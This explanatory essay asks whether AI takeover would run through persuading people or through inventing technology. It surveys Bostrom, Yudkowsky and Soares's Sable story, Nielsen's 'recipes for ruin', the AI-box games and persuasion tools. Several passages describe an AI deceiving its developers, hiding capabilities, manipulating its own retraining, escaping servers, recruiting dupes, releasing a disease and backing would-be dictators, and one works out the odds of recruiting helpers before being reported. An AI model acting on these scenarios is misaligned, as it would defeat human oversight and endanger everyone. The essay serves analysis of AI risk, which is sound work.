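# Whether AI takeover arguments require superhuman social skill or only superhuman engineering

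## What the question asks: power over people and power over nature

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, and humans cannot reverse it. People who worry about this disagree about how it would happen. Some describe an AI that invents technology so far ahead of everyone else's that armies, courts and elections stop mattering. Others describe one that gains power through people, by persuading, paying or threatening them, or by doing their work so much better that they come to depend on it. Skeptics doubt that intelligence readily leads to either kind of power. How a takeover would happen matters in practice because societal defences (institutions and measures that make society harder to deceive, corrupt, coerce or physically attack) might be very effective against one kind of takeover but not another.

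### Misaligned AI and the pull of power

The AI in these arguments is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Mild cases are common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Misalignment comes in degrees, and Thorstad notes that even a system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would count. Takeover arguments concern a far worse case, an AI whose goals leave it willing to push humanity aside.

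The standard reason for expecting such an AI to want power is that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives simple examples. An agent that no longer exists can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips, and resources and information widen what an agent can do. Thorstad objects that the thesis conflates claims of very different strength. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad still would not rob a bank, and an agent that seeks some power is very different from one that seeks enough to disempower humanity permanently. Tarsney finds "an element of truth" in the thesis but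 thinks it often predicts little about an agent whose goals are unknown, and more about an agent within reach of absolute power. The dispute about routes to takeover assumes that a misaligned AI does want control and is about what abilities it would need to get it.

Bostrom's term for winning is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no one can stop its holder from doing as it wishes. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) uses a separate term, major strategic advantage, for the ability to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, whether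 or not the AI ends up in charge. Takeover also differs from gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe as humans losing influence without any coordinated power-seeking, as machines out-compete them in one social function after another.

### Power over and power to

Bales (2024) shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems gaining power does not imply that humans lose it, because "power" means something different in each claim.

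"Power over" is the ability to get other agents to do what they would not otherwise do. It can be benign, as when a basketball coach has power over the team with the players' consent and for their good. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone "domination", which always has a loser because someone must be dominated. "Power to" is the ability to bring about a wide range of results in the world, and it doesn't require a loser. If a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before.

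The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to expect AI systems to gain "power to", the ability to achieve things. The claim that one party's gain is another's loss holds for "power over", or domination. Because the two claims concern different kinds of power, they don't together imply that humans will lose power as AI systems gain it.

Bales thinks the argument can be repaired by adding premises. An AI might seek power over people as a means, because human labour is useful to it or because free humans could switch it off or build a rival. This argument works best if the AI is strong enough to control people yet still needs or fears them, and if force serves it better than trade. Or an AI might gain "power to" in ways that hurt people without commanding anyone, for instance by taking limited land and raw materials. Much then depends on how broad its goals are. A stock-trading system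 whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or method, has a reason to take everything, while one whose goal is to give sound advice on one trade in the next minute has hardly any.

Humans can also lose in different ways. Bales separates domination from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent daily lives, and from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say over civilisation's direction. If humans kept a flourishing Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, humanity would be largely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Takeover as defined above is closest to disenfranchisement.

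The two kinds of power are easier to distinguish in history than in AI. The forum post *Three Notions of "Power"* (2024) compares Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774 despite his great authority and wealth, with Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who protected his family from smallpox that year by infecting them with cowpox. Louis's power over a country did not give him Jesty's ability to prevent the disease. The post's author guesses that a very capable AI would care little for dominance and would rely on trade and on solving problems. A commenter disagrees, and thinks that dominance underlies defence, law and taxes and will stay crucial when clever ideas are abundant.

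A social route is a path to takeover whose decisive steps work through people, by persuasion, payment, trade, authority or threats. An engineering route is one whose decisive steps work through new physical technology that people cannot resist. A much-discussed candidate is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. The routes do not match the two kinds of power exactly, because a new weapon is a product of "power to" but gives whoever points it at a government "power over" that government.

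### Bostrom's six superpowers

The best-known list of what an AI would need is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six "cognitive superpowers". The uses below follow Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*. The sorting into social, technical and mixed is not Bostrom's.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Technical |
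| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance, space transport | Technical |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering what people do | Social |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Mixed |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Mixed |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover | Mixed |

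The mixed entries are debatable. Strategy involves predicting an opponent, who at the start is human. Hacking is a technical skill, but intruders often get passwords by fooling employees. Money is useful only if someone accepts it as payment.

Bostrom counts an ability as one of these powers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. "Superhuman" has a weaker meaning here: better than the best human experts at the task, and not merely faster or more numerous. An AI that out-negotiated every living diplomat would be superhuman at negotiation but could still fall well short of Bostrom's threshold for social manipulation.

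An AI would not have to start with all six, either. Sotala argues that it needs only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover and could be mediocre at everything else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom holds that a system able to improve itself can develop whatever skills it lacks, including "empathy" and "political acumen". If so, an AI that starts with only engineering skill could later acquire social skill.

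### Taking a takeover story apart

Every takeover story is a chain of steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that each step needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. Bostrom's story has four phases. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself; the AI becomes the main force in its own improvement and grows enormously capable; it prepares in secret while pretending to be nice; and it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset. The first two phases seem to require only engineering skill, but the third also requires social skill, because the takeover fails if the AI can't fool its makers.

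It therefore helps to ask what ability each step toward takeover requires, at what level (ordinary, expert or superhuman), and what part people play in it. They may play none. They may be sellers who take the money and ask few questions, or unwitting helpers who do their normal jobs without knowing what the work is for. They may also be dupes who act on a falsehood the AI has told them, victims of threats, or willing allies who know what the AI is after and help it anyway.

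The following toy story is loosely modelled on the scenarios in Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), in which AI systems recruit people to rent servers and property for them, then build up military strength from that base.

| Step | Ability | Level | Part people play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI slips out of its developer's servers and rents others | Hacking | Expert | Sellers |
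| 2. It talks a businessman into fronting a company, on a false story | Persuasion | Ordinary | Dupe |
| 3. The company's contractors build an automated factory | Management, engineering | Expert | Unwitting helpers |
| 4. The factory makes a weapon that no army can resist | Technology research | Superhuman | None |

This is an engineering route even though people appear in three of its four steps, because the decisive step is the weapon. The AI only has to tell one person one plausible lie, which swindlers with no special gifts do every day. The story would still hold if no AI could ever charm a parliament, but it would fail if nobody could design such a weapon without decades of trials in the open. If we change the last row so that the AI induces the leaders of the nuclear powers to hand over command of their forces, the story becomes a social route. Steps one and two stay the same, but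 the superhuman entry moves from technology to persuasion.

The entries in the "level" column depend on the AI's circumstances as well as on the AI. Sotala observes that the skill needed for a dangerous biological attack depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Similarly, a bank that carefully checks who is behind a new company could raise the level needed for step two from ordinary to expert. Position can also substitute for skill. Sotala notes that whoever is authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with only human intelligence. The "none" in the last column is a strong assumption, because if people play no part from some step onwards, the AI must by then have reached self-sufficiency, the point at which AI systems can maintain and expand their own chips, power and factories without human labour.

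### Enough, or required?

An ability can be enough for takeover without being required for it, and people often confuse the two when they argue about AI. Some invented numbers show how much the difference matters. Suppose a misaligned AI wants control, and it has a 0.3 chance of having the social skill needed for a social route and, independently, a 0.2 chance of having the engineering ability needed for an engineering route.

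If either ability is enough, takeover fails only when the AI lacks both. The chance of that is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves a 0.44 chance of takeover. If takeover needs both abilities, its chance is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, about a seventh as large, even though each ability is just as likely as before. If the AI certainly lacks the social skill, the chance of takeover is 0.2 when either ability is enough and zero when both are needed, so takeover requires social skill only in the second case.

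Risk analysts call the "both" model conjunctive and the "either" model disjunctive. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a conjunctive disaster can be no more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive one is at least as likely as its most likely cause. Takeover arguments usually contain both structures. The steps within one story are conjunctive, so every added detail makes the story less probable. Alternative stories are disjunctive, so refuting one doesn't refute the others. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against drawing conclusions about overall risk from a single blocked step.

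The weak part of the sum is the assumption that the two routes are independent. Both start from the same misaligned AI and the same failure to notice it in time. If Bostrom is right that one skill can build another, strong engineering makes strong persuasion more likely. Some statistical evidence also suggests that AI abilities rise together. The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on different standard tests and, on its benchmark correlations data page, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Between tests from different categories it was still 0.68. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch reports that a single underlying dimension accounts for most of the pattern across thirty-nine benchmarks. Epoch concedes that some of the correlation arises because models released years apart will rank in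 the same order on almost any test. The test categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", with none for persuasion, so it remains a guess that an AI good at coding would also be good at persuading people.

Suppose the guess is right, and there is a 0.5 chance that the AI is very capable across the board. If it is, it has the social skill with probability 0.6 and the engineering ability with probability 0.4, independently; if not, it has neither. The overall chances of having each ability are still 0.3 and 0.2. But the chance of takeover is now 0.38 if either ability is enough and 0.12 if both are needed, so the first is about three times the second, instead of seven times. If every AI with the engineering ability also has the social skill, the figures are 0.3 and 0.2. The more strongly the two abilities are correlated, the less it matters whether takeover requires both.

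## The view that advanced technology alone is enough

The best-known case for the engineering route comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They think a misaligned AI much smarter than people would defeat humanity by inventing technology that people could not counter. MIRI's *The Problem* compares such a conflict to a twenty-first-century army fighting an eleventh-century one. The modern army would win even if its soldiers had no skill at persuasion.

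### One person and a beaker

Yudkowsky states this claim most compactly in the second item of *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He argues that a powerful enough mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, would easily reach overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". Such an AI would no longer need human power stations and chip factories, so it would lose nothing if humans disappeared.

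Yudkowsky's usual example is molecular nanotechnology. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The AI gets access to the internet.
2. It works out which proteins would assemble themselves into a crude microscopic factory.
3. It orders the ingredients from a commercial laboratory.
4. It bribes or persuades someone to mix them, without revealing that it is an AI.
5. The crude factory builds better machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and air.
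6. The machines spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once.

The AI has to win someone over only in step four, since the laboratory's staff are just filling an order. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post from around 2014, retells an older version of the story in which the helper in step four may be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". None of these takes superhuman skill, and money may be easy to find. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes a language model with an account on X that asked for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, donated by its audience. Step two is the one that requires superhuman ability, and how much of that design work an AI could do without laboratory trials is an open question.

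Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI would have to take this path. The third item in *AGI Ruin* lists several kinds of AI that would each be lethal if misaligned. One kind can build a nanosystem and has its developers' permission to do so. Another lacks permission but can get online anyway and pay someone to put the ingredients together. A third can build a smarter AI on computers it has hacked. A fourth understands people well enough to treat them as "manipulable machinery", given any two-way contact with them. The last can improve itself until it can either build the nanosystem or manipulate people.

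The argument needs only one of these cases to be possible. If someone proved that no AI could ever manipulate people, that would rule out the manipulator but not the nanosystem builders. The AI with permission doesn't even need the person with the beaker, because its makers have given it a laboratory. Yudkowsky expects careful developers to be drawn towards building something like this, because they would want to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI and he thinks only an AI of roughly that power could do it.

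### What a lower bound can show

Yudkowsky calls the nanotechnology story a "lower-bound model", not a forecast. If a human can think of a plan that would work, an AI far smarter than any human has at least that plan available, and probably better ones. A critic therefore has to show that the plan would fail, not just that a superintelligence would choose a different one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that living things show the least that the technology in the plan could do. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), they point to algae, which are in effect solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double in number in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build whatever protein their instructions specify, so machines of this general kind are possible. Evolution produced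 them through small changes, nearly all of which had to be useful on their own, and it built mostly with proteins, which weak forces hold in shape. Engineers can make several changes at once and choose stronger materials.

MIRI also sets a minimum for the AI's ability. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, completing about two hundred years of research every week. MIRI accepts that inventions need testing and that faster scientists don't make tests run faster. But it expects an AI to plan each test as carefully as the designers of a space probe do, and to favour tiny machines because experiments on them are quick.

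The lower-bound example holds only if every step in it would work, however. Algae show that microscopic self-copying factories can exist, but not that an AI in a data centre could design a new kind that obeys it, with a few laboratory orders and one helper. If that took years of failed trials, the plan would fail, and the argument would rest on the expectation that a smart enough AI would find another way. It might, but the example would no longer be a reason to think so. The argument also depends heavily on what "sufficiently powerful" means, the phrase Yudkowsky uses for the intelligence in the story. A sufficiently powerful mind could do almost anything physically possible. In practice, it matters how much power is sufficient and whether people would notice an AI approaching that level.

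One commenter on the 2014 post mocked AI takeover scenarios by imagining an AI in 1920 that takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. No human clerk can compete, so it ends up handling the finances of every big company. The serious objection behind the joke is that an ability that looks overwhelming today may be commonplace by the time any AI has it, because the same science will have given everyone else similar tools. Whether an AI has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what its opponents can do. The objection is good if progress is gradual and widely shared, but not if a single AI can do two centuries of research in a week.

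MIRI adds that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that it has ten plans, each with a 5 percent chance of working. If the plans are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 40 percent. But if all ten depend on designing molecules without trials, and the 5 percent is the chance that this can be done, they succeed or fail together and the total stays at 5 percent. A failed attempt might also alert people to the other plans.

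### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares tell one takeover story in full in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and SuperSummary's study guide summarizes it. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and leaves it working overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 chips. A human would need fourteen thousand years to think as much as Sable does that night, according to a passage quoted in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's comparison of the story with its own video retelling. Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitors can't interpret. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still unsolved when the book came out, but it holds back to avoid attention. It also words its thoughts so that the next round of training will strengthen its own plans.

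The table gives the rest of the plot. The sorting is not Yudkowsky and Soares's own.

| Step | Main ability | Part people play |
|---|---|---|
| Sable hides its plans and shapes its own retraining | Technical | Unwitting helpers |
| It steals a copy of itself and finds 2,000 chips to run it on | Hacking, fraud or blackmail | Victims |
| It swaps its own design into Galvanic's next public model | Hacking | Unwitting helpers |
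| It earns money and gathers helpers around the world | Social | Sellers, dupes, allies |
| It sabotages rival AI projects | Mixed | Victims, dupes |
| It designs a disease, which spreads from the laboratory of a researcher who says he was making a cure | Technical, then social | Dupe |
| The world turns to it for treatments and robot workers | Being indispensable | Dependants |
| It comes to understand its own workings and redesigns itself | Technical | Maintenance workers, dwindling in number |
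| It invents molecular machines and remakes the planet | Technical | None |

People play a part in every step except the last. Sable befriends lonely people, poses as a remote freelancer, influences lobbyists, bribes researchers and has a human front man install robots in a remote barn. Con artists and recruiters already do all of these things, but Sable can do them everywhere at once. The feats that no human team could match are technical: the disease, the redesign of its own mind and the molecular machines.

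The step in which the world turns to Sable is hard to classify. Nobody can resist the disease, which kills a tenth of humanity in six months. But Sable gains its hold on the economy because frightened people choose to devote every available chip to running it, and then stop resisting automation because so many workers have died. A society with another source of treatments could have chosen differently. So even in a story meant to show an AI winning through technology, Sable wins partly because the technology changes what people will agree to.

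Yudkowsky and Soares regard this long middle stretch as optional. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page on the book's website, they explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9, leaving out nearly all the human helpers.

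*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* gives two reasons for the ending, in which the superintelligence boils the oceans for coolant and turns the planets into computers and space probes. First, the ending is a best guess at what physics allows. The piece says it can't predict which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but considers it easier to predict that they would come close to the physical limits. It adds that exactly how close doesn't matter. Second, the ending is meant to convey the stakes, which the piece says extend far beyond one planet.

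The order of events supports this. The AI in *AGI Ruin* wins by using nanotechnology, whereas in the book nanotechnology arrives after people can no longer run the world without Sable. If molecular nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, the beaker story would no longer work, but the book's takeover would lose only its final stage.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe by which a bright teenager, with $10,000 and a month's work, could build something that destroys the world. He calls this a "recipe for ruin". Whether one exists depends on physics and existing human technology, not on AI.

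Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen worries that one might exist because matter keeps turning out to have properties that would once have sounded absurd. Someone who had never seen fire would hardly believe in a substance that feeds itself and can consume an area the size of a country. If the atmosphere had much more oxygen, fire might have come close to being such a recipe.

Nielsen then asks whether a superintelligent AI could find a recipe if there is one. This isn't obvious, because some discoveries may be too hard even for a superintelligence, and others need expensive equipment or long experiments. Nielsen's intuition is still that a superintelligence would be perfectly capable of finding one.

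Nielsen thinks people can't get an AI's good discoveries without the bad ones, because any deep enough understanding of the world can be used for both. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to semiconductors and modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) concludes that the danger lies in the power an AI confers, whoever uses it, and that whether the AI escapes human control isn't fundamental. *Which Future?* (2026) treats an AI takeover as a special case of a wider problem, technology that is easy to make and hard to defend against. Societies deal with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and watching for smoke, rather than by making matches safe. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014.

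This argument assumes less than Yudkowsky's, since it requires no self-copying machines or particular plan, only that something terrible remains to be discovered. It is also weaker support for a takeover, because an AI that could destroy the world might still be unable to control it. An AI that still relied on human power stations would destroy itself along with everyone else if it used a recipe for ruin. It could instead threaten to use one, as another commenter on the 2014 post suggests, quoting the line from *Dune* that whoever can destroy a thing controls it. But a threat works only if people believe it and give in, so the AI would then be relying on the social route.

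There is also little evidence for recipes of this kind. Nielsen reports that quite a few imaginative scientists with a broad view of technology find them plausible, while many other people can't conceive of one. These are only intuitions, although the scientists are perhaps the right people to ask. Nielsen thinks the best skeptical reply is that societies deal with dangers as they arise, as they did with the ozone hole. He answers that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

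### Whether the claim can be tested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, not about the systems that come before it. They also object that the book offers parables instead of evidence, and that one of its three parts consists entirely of the Sable story.

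Most of Barnett and colleagues' essay is about what AI systems want. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its real goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that by this logic a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. Microsoft, for example, can't easily be shut down, but it can't conquer the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range in which people can find faults and fix them.

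Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the complaint about stories in *Resources for Part II*. They agree that a scenario quickly becomes improbable as it gains detail, but they think the outcome can be easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to the same place. They compare this to playing the chess program Stockfish, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and that the story only illustrates them.

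The same page describes a slow scenario that partly answers the point about Microsoft. AI spreads through the economy without any breakthrough, and people patch its faults as they appear. Then, on an ordinary day, AI systems become able to push humanity aside by acting together. It is unclear how much people would learn along the way. MIRI thinks they might learn little about an AI's intentions, because any misaligned AI would have reason to behave well until it could win.

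The chess comparison shows that an outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not. But people are sure that Stockfish will beat them because it has beaten so many others, and the comparison is weaker because there is no such record of games between humanity and a superintelligence. Nielsen gives two reasons that partly excuse the missing detail. Describing a path to extinction precisely enough to convince everybody would make extinction easier, and a path that a human can describe in full doesn't, by definition, take superhuman intelligence to find. These are good reasons to excuse vagueness, but they aren't evidence that such a path exists.

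The complaint also applies to some of the people who make it. Someone who expects equally capable AI but thinks humans will stay in charge of it makes much the same predictions for the years before the threshold, so observations from those years will provide little evidence for one view over the other.

Parts of the engineering route are easier to test than the claim that some route exists. Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and says this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Predicting a protein's shape is still far from designing proteins that build a factory. If AI systems with expert knowledge still needed as many laboratory trials as human teams do, that would be strong evidence against the beaker story. It would be much weaker evidence against a takeover by an AI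 like Sable, which has months and plenty of people to run the trials.

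## The view that influence over people is the likelier way in

An AI running on a server can send text, pictures, sound and money, but for anything else it needs a machine it can control or a person who will help. People have the advantage of being everywhere and already holding the keys and passwords, and many will do odd jobs for a stranger who pays. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists three ways for an AI to act on the physical world, two of which depend on people: persuading collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands", and buying services and influence with money earned online. The third is hacking robots and automated laboratories.

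Bostrom places this work in a phase of covert preparation. The AI has a plan and hides how capable it has become, acting docile so that its programmers don't raise the alarm. If they keep it on an isolated computer, it talks them into connecting it to the internet or finds a hole in their security. It then spreads to more hardware and makes money, legally or illegally, until it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom thinks one "pliable accomplice" would probably be enough to complete this phase. Like the person with the beaker in Yudkowsky's story, the accomplice only has to follow simple instructions.

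An AI might also gain its other abilities through social skill. Bostrom suggests that an AI good at strategy could get human researchers to choose it as the system they work on improving.

Bostrom is less persuaded that an AI would rely on people to the end. An AI might win without new weapons by hijacking politics, manipulating financial markets or slanting the information people receive. But Bostrom suspects that this would be needlessly slow for an AI able to build machines that work at molecular speed. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues, in effect, that slowness is no handicap to an AI because it doesn't age. Each extra year of waiting, however, gives investigators another chance to catch the AI and other laboratories another chance to build a rival.

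### The AI-box role-plays

People who hear about these dangers often suggest keeping the AI in a box, meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky usually answered that a smarter-than-human AI would talk its way out. When a doubter insisted that no words could do that, Yudkowsky proposed a bet in which he would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. They would chat in private for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would collect $10 for keeping the AI in. Nathan Russell took the bet in March 2002 and David McFadzean took a second one, for $20, in July, and both let the AI out.

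Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI's player may lie and argue in any way, but may not offer the gatekeeper real money or arrange real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal the conversation, so outsiders can't read it and conclude that they would have refused.

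In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games, against people who had offered thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first, lost the next two and then gave up playing. He reveals only that there was no special trick.

The games are a fair answer to anyone who is certain that nothing could persuade them, since at least two people who were certain of it changed their minds. If a human can sometimes do this, a superhuman persuader could presumably do it more often. It is hard to conclude much else from the results, which Yudkowsky calls "strictly anecdotal evidence". The secrecy rule prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to the fictional AI or had a reason outside the game, such as wanting to warn other people about the danger. Yudkowsky won both games at small stakes and only one of three at large stakes. This fits the idea that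 people resist harder when they have more to lose, but five games are too few to show it.

Other players have had mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* recommends preparing a script and warns gatekeepers never to play against a friend, who will know which arguments work on them. The gatekeeper in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that post would answer every offer with the same polite refusal and expects to be bored for two hours.

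The games also leave out other people, because Yudkowsky's rules give one gatekeeper sole power over the decision and forbid real consultation with friends. A developer could require several people to agree, and they could tell one another what the AI had said. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee, whose members could report the AI's private offers to one another, but had no time to run it.

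### Persuasion tools

An AI can also affect what people believe without talking anyone into a particular act. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes six kinds of tool that might do this. Analysers test which messages work on which audiences. Feeders choose what people read, as search engines and news feeds already do. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches read the conversation and advise a human persuader what to say. Drugs might make people more suggestible. The sixth kind is an input that makes its target switch sides. Kokotajlo presumes it wouldn't work on humans but thinks it might work on AI systems, because an attacker who steals a copy of one can try inputs on it until one works.

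Kokotajlo gives several reasons why such tools might outpace people's defences. Some methods of persuasion work only after a lot of refinement for a particular kind of person. No human propagandist meets enough people to do this refining, but a system with records of millions of conversations could, and it would also learn quickly which messages had failed. Small advantages also compound, as in the *Persuasion Tools* example of messages that spread 10 percent better than their rivals. If that advantage applies to every round of sharing, then after twenty rounds there are almost seven times as many copies of the favoured message as of a rival (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7).

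Kokotajlo expects persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and society's ability to reason together to get somewhat worse. He gives a 5 percent chance that this problem is more important than AI alignment. People could cause the main harm he describes without any AI wanting power. They use the tools to strengthen their own ideologies, a few ideologies crowd out the others, and society becomes worse at noticing and solving problems, including misaligned AI.

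This is a good reason to expect that a misaligned AI would meet a weaker and more divided opposition, but it explains less well how the AI would take control. Slightly shifting the average opinion of ten million people is a different skill from getting a particular general to give a particular order, and an AI might be excellent at the first without being able to do the second.

### Backing people who already want power

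*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, offers a way around that difficulty. The AI can look for people who already want to rule, so it doesn't need to turn contented people into conspirators. It can back many of them at once and give more help to those who make progress. The post's author thinks an AI would probably have faster options, such as self-copying machines, so the claim is only that this path would be enough, not that an AI would choose it.

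The post grew out of an argument with a friend, who held that the market for power is mostly efficient. In an efficient financial market, easy profits vanish because traders spot them and compete for them. Likewise, if there were an easy way to gain power, ambitious people would already be using it and their rivals would have learned to block it. The friend added that an attacker can break into a computer that was working perfectly a minute earlier, whereas people notice that something odd is happening and resist, even before they understand what it is.

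In a discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that trades shares so well that it ends up with a large part of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would sooner close the stock markets, and make buyers sign on paper in person, than let one trader own everything. The AI's money would have value only as long as other people honoured it.

The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took power through influence over people. The friend's side can say that even dictators work within limits set by others, but Stalin had enough power to order the building of an atomic bomb, and a ruler with that much power could order the factories and robots an AI would need to do without humans. The friend's side can also say that these men were lucky in their times. The author agrees that luck played some part, but not that it explains everything. Lenin and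 Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, and Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. An AI can also wait for a crisis, and mass unemployment caused by AI might be one.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) similarly treats Hitler, who took over a continent with oratory and an understanding of people's prejudices, as a lower bound on what a superintelligent persuader could do. But Hitler also had a body to put in front of a crowd and a party whose members could see who was leading them. As one commenter on the LessWrong post observes, the same words persuade differently depending on who says them, and the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as talk. An AI could make up for some of this by recruiting a charismatic human, which is the plan in the post.

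The historical cases refute the strongest version of the objection, that nobody can rise from obscurity to absolute power in a modern state. We can't infer from them how often such attempts succeed, because we forget the would-be dictators who failed. An AI could improve its odds by backing many candidates, but only up to a point. If each has a 1 percent chance and their fortunes are independent, a hundred of them give the AI a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But they would be rivals for the same few positions, and an investigator who found the AI behind one might start looking for it behind the rest.

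The AI also has to keep control of the winner. Franz von Papen and other German conservatives helped Hitler into office in 1933 because they expected to control him, and they were badly wrong. An AI would know its candidate far better than Papen knew Hitler, but a dictator who learned where it was running could send soldiers to switch it off.

The post's most worrying candidates are the heads of AI companies, who are already inclined to think well of AI and talk to the best models before anyone else does. With one of them on its side, an AI could hide spyware in the code that person's company's models write for customers around the world, and could approach close to a billion people through the company's chatbot. The market for power looks much less efficient here, because the position is new and people have had little time to learn how to guard it.

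One reader of the post doubts that AI will be persuasive enough soon. Humans have been evolving to persuade one another for a very long time, but not to do mathematics, so this reader guesses that superhuman mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion. Other readers assume that AI will be persuasive and question what would follow. One thinks that if everyone gets persuasive AI, more people will compete for power, and power will end up more evenly spread. Another asks what an AI would do with its power if it still couldn't run the world without people. The answer in the thread is that it would convince everyone that AI is safe, speed up work on robots, and take over once the robots could keep everything running.

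### A million approaches

An AI with modest persuasive skill could try to compensate by talking to a great many people at once, but anyone it approaches might report it. If it approaches a million people and 0.1 percent agree to help, it gains 1,000 helpers, more than most conspiracies have had. But if 1 percent report it, there are also 10,000 reports, or ten for every helper.

The numbers look better if the AI needs only a few people. Suppose that each approach ends in help, in a report or in neither, and that the outcomes are independent. If the chance of help is *s* and the chance of a report is *r*, the chance that the first helper comes before the first report is *s*/(*s* + *r*), and the chance of getting *n* helpers before any report is that fraction multiplied by itself *n* times. With *r* fixed at 1 percent, this gives:

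| People who agree to help | One helper before any report | Ten helpers | A hundred helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| 50% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

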